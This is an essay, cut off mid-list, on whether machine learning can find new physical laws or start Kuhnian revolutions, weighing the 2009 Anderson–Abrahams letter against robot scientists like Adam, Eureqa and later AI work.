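# Can machine learning produce scientific revolutions or new physical laws? The 2009 objection of Anderson and Abrahams and the evidence since

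## The 2009 letter and the two papers it answered

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Given enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs, for example, it can label new ones. Scientists use machine learning to predict protein shapes, look for drugs and find faint patterns in large sets of measurements. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it could also find a new law of nature or overturn the theory that a whole field uses.

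"Machines Fall Short of Revolutionary Science", a letter by the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams, appeared in *Science* on 19 June 2009 (p. 1515). Even if machines did contribute something to normal science, the two argued, "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution" and in that way arrive at new laws of physics. In the terms of the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, normal science extends a field's accepted theories and methods, and a revolution replaces them with others that are partly incompatible with the old.

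That sentence is quoted in an article on automated discovery that *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, ran about three years later. *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009), a reply that the builders of one of the criticised machines sent to *Science* in August 2009, is the source used here for the rest of the argument. It quotes Anderson and Abrahams as calling the builders "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise" and writing that normal science "does not contribute very much to the advancement of knowledge". As the reply summarises it, the letter's argument has two premises, that normal science adds little and that machines may come to do normal science but will never do revolutionary science because they lack a mechanism for it.

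This reconstruction comes partly from an opponent, so it needs some care. The word "never" comes from the reply. Anderson and Abrahams wrote that they saw no mechanism, which describes what two physicists could make out in 2009 and is much weaker than a prediction for all time.

Both men were theorists of condensed matter, the physics of solids, liquids and the collective behavior of very many atoms. Anderson, of Princeton, shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Abrahams had taught at Rutgers since 1956. Anderson's best-known idea is localization, in which disorder in a material traps electrons that would otherwise spread through it. According to Princeton University's *Nobel laureate and Princeton physicist Philip Anderson dies at age 96* (2020), he later worked with Abrahams and two others to turn the idea into a theory with precise predictions. The paper the four wrote in 1979 became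 one of the most cited in the *Physical Review* journals, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *In Memoriam Elihu Abrahams*. Abrahams told Communications of the ACM that he had seen nothing since the 2009 letter to change his mind. He died in 2018, and Anderson died in 2020.

Anderson had held a low opinion of normal science for at least ten years by then. In a magazine column, *Why Do They Leave Physics?*, Anderson (1999) complained that the people who hire and fund physicists had stopped believing in further revolutions and thought that all that was left was to "grub away" within accepted paradigms. He blamed the same belief for a funding bias towards heavy computer use, and called "computational physics" an oxymoron. He thought physics needed people who could pose new questions more than it needed people who were good at answering well-posed old ones, so a machine that answered a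 question set by its makers was unlikely to impress him.

### Adam, the robot scientist

*Science* had published two papers on automated discovery in its issue of 3 April 2009. One, by Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University and colleagues at Cambridge, described a robot named Adam. Adam is a laboratory about the size of an office cubicle, with a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers, three robot arms, and software that decides which experiments to run. The University of Cambridge (2009) described it as probably the first machine to have independently discovered new scientific knowledge.

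The knowledge concerned baker's yeast. Yeast cells live by chemical reactions, and each reaction depends on an enzyme, a protein that speeds it up. The cell makes each enzyme from instructions in its genes. For some enzymes, called orphan enzymes, biologists knew that the reaction took place in yeast but not which gene was responsible. Adam's task was to find those genes.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the loop step by step. The software starts from a logical model of yeast metabolism, which is a large set of statements about genes, enzymes and chemicals, and lists the enzymes with no known gene. For each one, it searches a database for genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms. It then searches the yeast genome for similar sequences, because similar genes often descend from a common ancestor and keep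 its function. Each match is a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes the enzyme. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it.

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King gives the example of 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an orphan enzyme that is a possible target for antifungal drugs. The database contained a rat gene for the enzyme, and the yeast genome contained three genes with similar sequences, so the software produced three hypotheses.

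The next step is deduction. If a particular gene encodes the enzyme, then a yeast strain that lacks the gene should respond differently to certain nutrients, which the metabolic model identifies. Adam takes the strain from its freezer and grows it alongside ordinary yeast, both with and without one of these nutrients. It can start up to a thousand of these experiments a day, each lasting about four days. King's team also designed the software to assign every hypothesis a probability and every experiment a cost, then look for the series of experiments that should eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest cost.

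Adam infers the effects of genes and enzymes from yeast growth because it cannot observe them directly. Its instruments record how much light passes through each culture, which tracks how much the yeast has grown. The software turns these readings into growth curves and extracts quantities such as the growth rate and the delay before growth begins. Most differences between cultures with and without a gene are tiny, since biologists had long ago found the genes whose removal has an obvious effect. Adam uses a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the outputs of many simple decision rules, to test whether the curves really differ. The result counts for or against the hypothesis and can be added to the model of metabolism, and then the cycle can begin again.

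Adam produced and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Its experiments supported twelve that were new to biology. For six others, the team later found published evidence that the database had missed. The team also tested the three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase by hand, and the results supported all three. King thinks this may settle a puzzle about fifty years old. Biologists had probably missed the answer because several genes share one function and the enzyme also takes part in related reactions.

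One of Adam's conclusions seems to have been wrong. Its experiments pointed to a certain gene as the source of the enzyme glutaminase, but that gene is known to make part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which alone could account for the odd growth. Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene does both jobs. Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation, so the software could not consider the better explanation. This case illustrates much of what Anderson and Abrahams doubted. Adam reasoned well enough within its model to find things that people had missed, but nothing in its loop could have added a new kind of cause to the model.

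Its makers called the knowledge it produced modest but not trivial, and in their reply to the letter they granted that no machine at the time could do revolutionary science. King also qualified the word "autonomous". The hardware and software often broke down and a technician had to fix them, but forming and testing hypotheses needed no human effort. In answer to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a computing machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, he repeated Alan Turing's reply that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

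A few years later King told Communications of the ACM that Adam held far more facts than any human but had no deep understanding of biology, and that such understanding is probably needed to handle concepts in new ways. So he and the two physicists disagreed about Adam's successors but hardly about Adam itself.

### Eureqa, symbolic regression and what came later

The second paper of 3 April, *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), was closer to the physicists' own field. Schmidt and Lipson claimed that their program, which became known as Eureqa, had discovered physical laws "from scratch" in recordings of moving objects, with no prior knowledge of physics or geometry. Its results included the law of energy conservation for a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum and can swing chaotically. The laws were already in textbooks,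 and undergraduates study the same apparatus. The paper's first reference is an essay by Anderson, which Schmidt and Lipson cite for the idea that symmetry underlies nearly all physical laws.

Their method was a form of symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers that best fit the data. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. It builds candidate formulas from pieces such as plus, times, sine, constants and the measured quantities, keeps those that fit the data better, and recombines them into new candidates. The result is an equation that physicists can read, check and debate.

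Much of machine learning produces no such equation. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the examples. A trained network may predict very well without offering anything a person would recognise as a theory. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, call such systems oracles. Their leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence with superhuman accuracy but contributes no theory of how proteins fold.

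Language models are also neural networks, developed after the letter. Engineers first train one to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as a search engine or a programming language. Adam worked on a fixed set of statements about yeast, and Eureqa on columns of numbers. Language models changed the argument because they take in and produce the prose and mathematics in which scientists put forward new ideas. Kaiser and colleagues think that Anderson and Abrahams were right to be sceptical in 2009, since no program could then reason formally or manipulate concepts with anything like human flexibility. Given language models, they no longer find a mechanism far-fetched.

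The same issue of *Science* also carried a commentary on automated research by the computer scientists David Waltz and Bruce Buchanan. According to *Researchers Wanted* (2009), a summary from the National Science Foundation, they accepted that a single program could now carry out the whole cycle from question to experiment to new question. They advised scientists to treat such programs as intelligent assistants and to choose which assistant suits which task. This leaves people to decide which questions are worth asking, a view Anderson could have agreed with.

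### Two questions in one sentence

Anderson and Abrahams wrote "thereby" where the paraphrase above has "in that way". The word implies that new physical laws are found through scientific revolutions. If that is right, a machine that cannot start a revolution cannot find a new law either. Without that link, two questions need separate answers. The first is whether a machine can find a new law, meaning a general relation between physical quantities that holds beyond the data it came from and predicts cases nobody has tried. The second is whether a machine can start a revolution, so that a scientific community gives up some of its concepts and standards for others.

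A machine could find a new law without causing a scientific revolution. Symbolic regression on measurements of a new material might produce a formula that correctly predicts the behavior of every later sample. That formula would be a strong candidate for a law, but physicists would not have to give up any concepts, because people chose the quantities used in the search. Kaiser and colleagues distinguish symbolic regression from revolutionary theory for this reason. A revolution can also happen without a new mathematical law. Darwin transformed biology with a theory that contained no equations, and Ronald Fisher later put it in mathematical form.

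The link is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's own work. *More Is Different* (Anderson 1972), which Schmidt and Lipson cite, argued that each level of complexity in nature needs its own laws and concepts, which nobody can simply deduce from the laws for particles. His 1979 paper with Abrahams fits this description, since it gave physicists new and exact predictions about electrons in disordered materials without changing quantum mechanics. Anderson did not consider such results less important. *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson 1991) disputed the claim, made by two physicists, that the fundamental laws had been known since the 1920s and that fields other than particle physics merely applied them. Anderson asked what localization was if it was not fundamental.

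He could perhaps have kept the link, because in the same column he wrote that the study of complexity had brought a new set of paradigms into physics, and he called the change an "infinitely quiet revolution". If revolutions can be that quiet, localization may have arrived through one. A machine could then prove the letter wrong by doing what Anderson and Abrahams did in 1979, without having to match Newton or Einstein.

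## What Kuhn meant by a revolution, and where laws fit

Anderson and Abrahams took their vocabulary from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a book on the history of physics, astronomy and chemistry. Its central term is "paradigm". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that attracts a lasting group of followers and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. In the wider sense, which applies here, it also includes what a community learns from such achievements: theories, methods, instruments and standards for judging an answer.

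Electricity got its first paradigm in the eighteenth century. Before that, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction to be the basic phenomenon, others gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's version of the fluid theory explained the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge, and most of his colleagues adopted the theory. By about 1780, researchers could take the foundations of their field for granted and work on more detailed problems.

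Work on those finer problems is normal science. Scientists measure the facts that the paradigm marks as important, bring theory and observation closer together, and fill in what the original achievement left vague. Newton's theory implied that a single constant sets the strength of gravity everywhere, but nobody had an apparatus that could measure it until Henry Cavendish in the 1790s, about a century later. Kuhn called such work "mopping-up", but he also thought that applying Newton's laws to new problems was probably the most brilliant scientific work of the eighteenth century. Anderson and Abrahams used his term without sharing his admiration for the work.

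An anomaly is a result that the paradigm has not prepared scientists for. In 1895 Wilhelm Roentgen noticed that a coated screen some distance from his shielded cathode ray tube glowed when it should have stayed dark. Seven weeks of experiments convinced him that he had found a new kind of ray, the X-ray. At least one other investigator had seen the glow without discovering anything. Kuhn concluded that people usually notice something new only if they know precisely what to expect. The same should hold for a machine, because a program cannot pick out an anomaly without a detailed prediction to compare with its data.

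When anomalies persist, a field may enter a crisis. Chemists in the mid-eighteenth century believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Yet metals gain weight when roasted, and chemists kept finding more cases. They could stretch the theory to fit, for instance by giving phlogiston negative weight. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists studying gases, which Kuhn regarded as a typical symptom of crisis. In the second edition of the book he added that a crisis usually comes before a revolution but does not have to.

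### What changes in a revolution

When one paradigm replaces another, four things can change separately, and the end of phlogiston shows all of them.

Antoine Lavoisier's new theory held that burning bodies take something from the air. The concept of oxygen was also new. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas we now call oxygen and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier at first thought it was very pure air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. He still believed, wrongly, that it contained a "principle of acidity", an idea chemists dropped only after 1810.

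The standards for judging theories changed too. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain this, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Quantum mechanics later made these legitimate scientific questions again. Finally, the community had to convert to the new theory. Most chemists did so within about a decade, but Priestley never accepted it.

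A program might supply the theory and the concept, but the other two changes happen among scientists. Kuhn held that no standard for choosing between paradigms is higher than the assent of the relevant community. Taken literally, this means that no individual, not even Lavoisier, can create a revolution. The letter's demand for a "mechanism" makes sense only if it means a way to produce the ideas that start a revolution.

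Kuhn wrote that a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else. Astronomers, for example, could treat X-rays as one more addition to knowledge, while physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes had to rethink their equipment and repeat old experiments. Kuhn complained that readers thought only of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

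Kuhn's most disputed term is incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between paradigms. People on either side use the same words differently and disagree about which problems matter. His best-known example is mass. In Newton's physics the total mass never changes, while in Einstein's mass can turn into energy. Physicists can derive equations that look like Newton's from Einstein's theory by assuming speeds far below that of light, or (v/c)² ≪ 1. Kuhn denied that these equations are Newton's laws, because their symbol for mass still means Einstein's mass.

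### Laws without revolutions

Kuhn's own book counts against the letter's "thereby", which ties new physical law to revolution. His chapter on normal science lists three quantitative laws: Boyle's, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume; Coulomb's, for the force between electric charges; and Joule's, for the heat that a current produces in a resistance. He places all three in what he calls the articulation of a paradigm, which is part of normal science. So on Kuhn's account, a machine confined to normal science could still find a new law.

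The same passage also gives the sceptics some support, because Kuhn denied that anyone finds such laws by examining measurements made without a theory. Boyle's experiments were inconceivable until people thought of air as an elastic fluid, to which they could apply what they knew about the pressure of liquids. Before Coulomb, experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple pattern. Coulomb built a special apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already believed that each particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, his result surprised no one, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

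People built the pendulums and chose which motions to record, which weakens the claim that Eureqa found laws "from scratch". But this does not show that a machine cannot find a law. Coulomb is credited with discovering a law, even though he did not invent the concept of electric charge.

Some laws need a small revolution. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn compared two equations about electric circuits. The first, H = RI², gives the heat H that a current I produces in a resistance R. Physicists already knew what all three symbols meant when they learned it, so it only added to their knowledge. The second is Ohm's law, I = V/R, where V is the voltage. Ohm's law could not have been right while "current" and "resistance" kept their old meanings, and many physicists opposed it. Kuhn suspected that every revolution involves giving up some statement that had been partly true by definition.

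The comparison suggests a practical way to test a machine's formula, by asking whether accepting it would force anyone to change what a symbol means. Symbolic regression starts from columns of numbers whose meanings people have already fixed, so it is well suited to laws like the one for heat. To find Ohm's law in the 1820s, it would have needed measurements of quantities that physicists had not yet agreed how to define.

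### Fitted formulas, effective laws and fundamental laws

The letter might also mean something narrower by "physical law" than Kuhn did. Boyle's law is enough to show the possible meanings.

Suppose a student measures the volume of some trapped air at ten different pressures. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can fit every reading exactly, including the measurement errors, but it will probably be badly wrong outside the range of the readings. It is a fitted formula, which only summarizes the data used to produce it. Boyle's law, which holds that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, will miss most of the readings slightly, but it will predict the next reading well, and readings for other gases too. It is a physical law because it holds beyond the original data.

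Boyle's law is also an effective law, meaning that it holds only for certain systems or conditions. It breaks down for a gas that is close to turning liquid. It is not a fundamental law, which would not follow from any deeper law, because it can be derived from the motion of molecules.

If Anderson and Abrahams meant fundamental laws, their link to revolution becomes more plausible, but the demand becomes very hard for anyone to meet. The particle physicist Steven Weinberg explained this difficulty in a 1998 essay on Kuhn in The New York Review of Books. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, leaves out gravity and contains at least eighteen constants that physicists adjust to fit experiments. Many physicists regard it as a low-energy approximation to some unknown theory, so the best current law of matter is an effective law with fitted constants.

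In "More Is Different", Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same laws, those of electrodynamics and quantum theory, and he called only these laws "fundamental". He denied only that knowing them was enough to explain how matter behaves. For example, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, thirty years before they explained it.

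Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about thirty billion times a second. A stationary state of the molecule is therefore an equal mixture of both orientations, as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed a still heavier one flipping, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms never turns into its mirror image. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but for the large one it no longer helps to think about the symmetrical mixture. Anderson's general term for this is broken symmetry, in which a large system settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it.

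Anderson wrote that finding the laws and concepts of a higher level takes as much creativity as work at the level below. He argued that deriving the football shape of some atomic nuclei from fundamental laws with a computer would require two impossible steps, solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite one. This is an argument against calculating higher-level behavior from lower-level laws. Symbolic regression does not attempt this. It starts from measurements at the level where the law is supposed to hold, which is where Anderson thought physicists had to start.

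By Anderson's standards, a law that a machine found for a complex system could count as new physics, because complex systems deserve laws of their own. An equation for one alloy might still not have interested him, since the examples he cared about, broken symmetry and localization, are concepts that apply to many materials. A program would come much closer to that kind of concept if it found a previously unknown quantity that explained why a hundred alloys behave alike.

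### Planck's formula

A formula can also change its status after someone finds it. In 1900 experimenters in Berlin were measuring how much radiation a hot cavity gives off at each frequency. Wilhelm Wien's formula worked at high frequencies and failed at low ones. Max Planck treated the cavity walls as a set of tiny oscillators, each with an average energy U and an entropy S. He then looked at R, the reciprocal of the second derivative of S with respect to U. Apart from a minus sign, R was proportional to U where Wien's formula held, and to U² in the new low-frequency measurements. Planck simply added the two:

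R = −(aU + bU²)

The temperature T comes in through the rule 1/T = dS/dU. Integrating, and using a known rule for how the spectrum depends on frequency ν, gives

U = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where h and k are constants that experiments fix. The formula matched the measurements. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory* (1920), Planck was frank about what he had at that point. Even if it proved perfectly accurate, he thought, it would only be a lucky interpolation, and he started looking for its physical meaning on the day he found it.

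By December Planck had a derivation. He counted the ways of sharing energy among the oscillators, and to make the counting work he treated the energy as if it came in portions of size hν. He does not seem to have regarded this as a new hypothesis about nature in 1900 or 1901. Albert Einstein and others came to that view over the following years, and by the late 1920s physicists had quantum mechanics.

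So the same equation was a fit in October 1900, a law once further measurements agreed with it, and part of a revolution some years later. There was an early sign that it was more than a fit. Unlike the coefficients of the student's polynomial, the value of k from radiation measurements could be used to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. Independent methods later confirmed that number.

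A modern symbolic regression program could plausibly have found the October formula from the Berlin data. It is less likely to have taken the December step, because none of the readings measured portions of energy. But anyone judging a machine's formula in its first few months, like a physicist judging the October formula in the autumn of 1900, has no reliable way to tell what it will lead to.

### Neptune and Vulcan

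Mismatches between theory and observation are just as hard to judge. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that Newton's laws were correct and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to Le Verrier's position.

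In 1859 Le Verrier reported a smaller problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the sun was moving faster than Newton's theory allowed, by 43 arcseconds a century in modern measurements (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Some reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet. He had built the theory from premises that the data did not require.

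Kuhn also describes an older anomaly in the motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the theory predicted only half of the observed motion. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Mercury's much smaller discrepancy did come from a flaw in the theory, so scientists could not use the size of an anomaly to decide whether the law needed changing.

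A program can't explain every anomaly with a hidden object, or it would find Neptune and then keep looking for Vulcan. Nor can it change the law at every anomaly, since it would have rejected Newton's theory because of the moon. Kuhn argued that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury, even after many years, and by Kuhn's account Mercury played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity. If he is right, spotting anomalies is the easier part of the job, and someone or something still has to come up with the rival theory.

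### Doubts about Kuhn

Many historians and philosophers think Kuhn exaggerated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), scholars dispute whether any revolution in his strict sense has ever happened, and what one would be. Historians who stress continuity find that the supposed revolutionaries still worked partly within the old traditions and relied heavily on their predecessors. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield had already written in 1961, in a discussion of Copernicus, that thorough-going revolutions in science were "just about out of the question".

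Weinberg admired Kuhn's account of normal science but thought his account of revolutions was seriously misleading. He pointed out that physicists learn Newton's mechanics first and still use it after learning Einstein's. "Mass" today usually means rest mass, which is close to what it meant before relativity. In forty years of work on elementary particles, he had not seen the standards for a good theory change suddenly. He thought only the move from Aristotle's physics to Newton's really fitted Kuhn's description.

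In place of incommensurable paradigms, Weinberg proposed that a mature theory has a "hard" part and a "soft" part. The hard part is the equations and an understanding of what the symbols mean in practice and where the equations apply. It lasts, though physicists may learn that it is an approximation. The soft part is the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work, and it can change completely. For example, James Clerk Maxwell thought of electric and magnetic fields as tensions in a material called the ether, and physicists kept his equations after they dropped the ether.

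Kuhn could reply that Weinberg was judging theories after the confusion had passed. Weinberg partly conceded this, granting that people who take part in a revolution are in a sense living in two worlds, and that Kuhn's later history of the quantum had shown him that he had misread what Planck was doing. But Weinberg has the better case about whether physicists can understand both sides of a revolution, since they teach and use both the old theory and the new one.

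This criticism leaves no useful form of the strict version of the letter's claim. If a revolution requires a complete break in understanding, then no machine has made one, but perhaps no physicist since Newton has either, so we can't learn anything about machines from their failure. A weaker version is still defensible, because scientists sometimes adopt a theory that uses concepts its predecessor lacked, and give up some of their old beliefs in the process. Weinberg's view allows for this, since he called relativity and quantum mechanics revolutions. Whether a machine could come up with such a theory, and give physicists good reason to adopt it, does not depend on incommensurability. The question about laws depends even less on Kuhn's ideas. On Weinberg's view, a machine that found a correct new equation relating quantities physicists already understood would have added to the part of physics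 that lasts, even if people had to supply the picture to go with it.

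## The argument premise by premise

Written out as steps, the argument of Anderson and Abrahams has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientific work is either normal or revolutionary.
2. Normal science adds little to knowledge.
3. Machines can do normal science at most.
4. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which a machine could create a revolution.
5. New physical laws come only from revolutions.
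6. So machines will not establish new physical laws.

Anderson and Abrahams state only two of these steps in their own words, the low value of normal science and the lack of a mechanism. They took the division into two kinds of science from Kuhn, and they link laws to revolutions only with the word "thereby". The phrase "even if machines did contribute" leaves open whether machines can do normal science at all. Readers have to supply the conclusion.

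The argument also has a gap, because a mechanism can exist without being known. In 1840 nobody knew what was pulling Uranus off course, but something was. Machines might likewise be capable of revolutionary science even though nobody knows how. To rule this out, the argument would have to claim that no mechanism is possible, rather than that none is known. King's team read the letter as making that stronger claim. Byrne and colleagues reported it as saying that there is no possible "mechanism", with only the word "mechanism" in quotation marks. Two years later, in Scientific American, King gave a milder version of Anderson's view, that paradigm-changing work may be too deep to automate.

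### The reply from King's team

The conclusion does not depend on whether normal science has little value. That affects only how much the conclusion matters, because a machine confined to normal science is a disappointment only if normal science is worth little. Anderson seems to have thought of such work as already half mechanical. In a lecture in Tokyo, excerpted on a page of quotations titled *Philip Warren Anderson*, he called it "automatic crank-turning and data-collecting" and said that creating new science was literally a creative act.

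Byrne and colleagues answered that this dismisses the vast bulk of science as unimportant and "must surely be wrong". This answer is weak because most of an activity can produce little of its value. They could have used Kuhn's own examples instead. Normal science produced Boyle's, Coulomb's and Joule's laws, as well as the generations of careful Newtonian calculation that revealed the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession.

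*Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) builds this dependence into its account of physics. It replaces the single ruling paradigm with a "Polydoxon", the set of all theories that still fit the evidence. Revolutionary work adds something novel to the set or radically shrinks it. Normal work mostly stays inside the set, but some of it makes "enabling moves" that prepare the field to reach beyond it. On this account, a machine that did only normal science could still contribute to a revolution.

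King had another answer to the complaint that machines do only normal science. *Automating Science* (King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, 2018) granted that no robot scientist could do revolutionary science and added that very few human scientists can either. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that Adam is a scientist, but Anderson and Abrahams could have responded that a few people have done revolutionary science and no machine has.

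The 2009 reply to the missing-mechanism objection was that some critics' inability to imagine a mechanism "does not eliminate the possibility that one exists". This is plainly right as logic, but a failed search can still be evidence, depending on how well the searchers know what they are looking for. Astronomers' failure to find Vulcan was informative because they knew roughly where it had to be. Nobody in 2009 had a comparable description of the mechanism behind a scientific revolution, for machines or for people. A careful observer could have studied Einstein in 1904, when he was a patent clerk, and seen no mechanism. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) points out that neither Kuhn nor Popper explained how scientists create new paradigms.

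The reply's final objection was that the two physicists had ignored revolutionary science that people and machines might do together but neither could do alone. Such teams might succeed, but that is a different question from whether a machine can produce a revolution by itself. If a program had found Planck's October formula, he would have been spared an interpolation, but he would still have had to work out the derivation he presented in December. Anderson would surely have credited that revolution to Planck. A team's success would count against the letter only if the machine contributed something, such as a concept, that its human partners could not have reached.

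The division of labor has changed greatly since then. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that the scientist's part can now shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Anderson might have minded this less than one would expect, because choosing the objective was the part he valued most.

### Science as chess

The mechanism Byrne and colleagues proposed was gradual improvement, as in chess. Chess players range continuously from weak to strong, and computers moved up that range as hardware and software improved, until they played at world championship level. Byrne and colleagues claimed that science has a similar range, from the robot scientists of the time, through most human scientists, to Darwin or Newton. They cited the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek, who had said that the best physicist in a hundred years' time may well not be human.

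A chess program starts from the current position, lists the legal moves and the opponent's replies to each, and continues as far as time allows. There are far too many possible games to check them all, so, as the social scientist Anicker (2026) notes, the program has to choose which lines of play to calculate. Because the rules define a win, programmers don't have to judge the quality of the chess to tell whether the program is choosing well. They can play a new version against the old one a thousand times and count the results.

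King himself wrote in Scientific American that science is harder to automate than chess, because chess is "a bounded, abstract world" of 64 squares and 32 pieces and scientific experiments take place in the physical world. Physical experiments make progress slower and more expensive, but Adam had already shown that a machine could run them. Chess also has a rule for winning, which is a bigger problem for the comparison.

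Normal science often has something like a rule for choosing between hypotheses. King's team programmed Adam to eliminate all but one hypothesis as cheaply as possible, and Schmidt and Lipson's program could compare two equations by their errors. Patrick Langley, who worked on the early discovery program BACON, described discovery to Communications of the ACM as a search "through a space of laws and models". A search needs a way of telling better from worse, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, major revolutions are usually thought to change the goals and methodological standards of research.

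Suppose someone in 1775 had built a program to score theories of combustion. If it gave points for explaining why metals resemble one another, phlogiston theory would do well and Lavoisier's would get nothing, but Lavoisier's would win easily if it gave points for getting the weights right. The chemists were arguing partly about which of these should count, whereas no move in chess can change the definition of checkmate.

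The result also comes late. A chess game ends at a known moment with a known score, but according to *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019), people have usually recognised paradigm changes only afterwards, and even then it is very hard to say exactly when one happened. The feeling that a revolution is under way has been wrong much more often than right. A program that improved by winning and losing would have very few results to learn from.

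Still, some standards outlast revolutions. General relativity got Mercury's orbit right and Newton's theory did not, and physicists on both sides could check the numbers. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* defends the view that science has "a paradigm for paradigms", a standard above individual theories. If that is correct, choosing between paradigms is somewhat more like chess than Kuhn allowed. People have also made scientific revolutions without a rule for winning. The lack of such a rule is therefore an objection to building a revolutionary machine by improving it against a fixed score, but there may be other ways to build one.

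King still made the chess argument in a 2026 interview, AIhub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, but said it works "if you agree there is no sharp cutoff" between current technology and Newton or Einstein. Anderson and Abrahams claimed there is a cutoff when they divided normal from revolutionary science, so asserting a "continuum" restates the dispute without settling it.

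Adam's mistake about the enzyme glutaminase gives the physicists some support. A faster Adam would have tested more genes and still missed the better explanation. Sparkes and colleagues admitted that Adam's artificial intelligence fell short of what people expect of innovative thought. They hoped a richer model and better reasoning would bring it closer, but people would have had to write that model.

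Other evidence favors King, because it suggests that AI agents can fail at whole projects without lacking some special ability. *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes a study of 57 AI agents that completed individual research tasks about 70 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of whole projects, from idea to written report. Failures at individual steps could compound to produce this gap. If a project has thirteen steps and each independently succeeds 70 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds about 1 percent of the time, since 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, about half the projects succeed. The thirteen steps are only an illustration, and none of the projects in the study was a scientific revolution.

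Those agents are already old. *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) quotes the chemistry laureate Michael Levitt as "completely blown away in the past year" by how far AI had risen from the level of a junior research assistant. The two sides disagree about whether this progress will continue as far as scientific revolutions, and intuition has been a poor guide to how far AI can go. King told AIhub that people once thought chess needed broad human understanding, and that he had not expected language models to work so well from larger networks and more data.

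### Where the two sides stood in 2012

By the time Communications of the ACM returned to the dispute in 2012, Lipson and colleagues had given a program measurements of how yeast breaks down sugar and about a thousand random equations, from which it developed a set that fitted the data. Lipson said that an expert still had to look at the equations and "ponder their meaning". Langley thought the work technically sound but pointed out that the model had only seven dimensions and that the program's running time might grow exponentially for more complex models. Abrahams said that nothing since the letter had changed his mind, and this work seems to give him little reason to change it.

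King himself doubted that Adam could produce a hypothesis cleverer than a person's, and said that "the things which the great scientists do are still a long way off". He expected robots to be able to do almost any experiment in a wet biology laboratory within about twenty years, a forecast about normal science. Anderson and Abrahams had said only that they saw no mechanism. King identified what Adam lacked, a deep understanding of biology, which gave programmers a more definite goal.

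### An attempt to specify the mechanism

Kaiser and colleagues took up the letter's challenge directly in 2024. They proposed three conditions that an AI would have to meet before it could generate a revolutionary mathematical theory:

1. It can formally conjecture, derive and prove mathematical statements.
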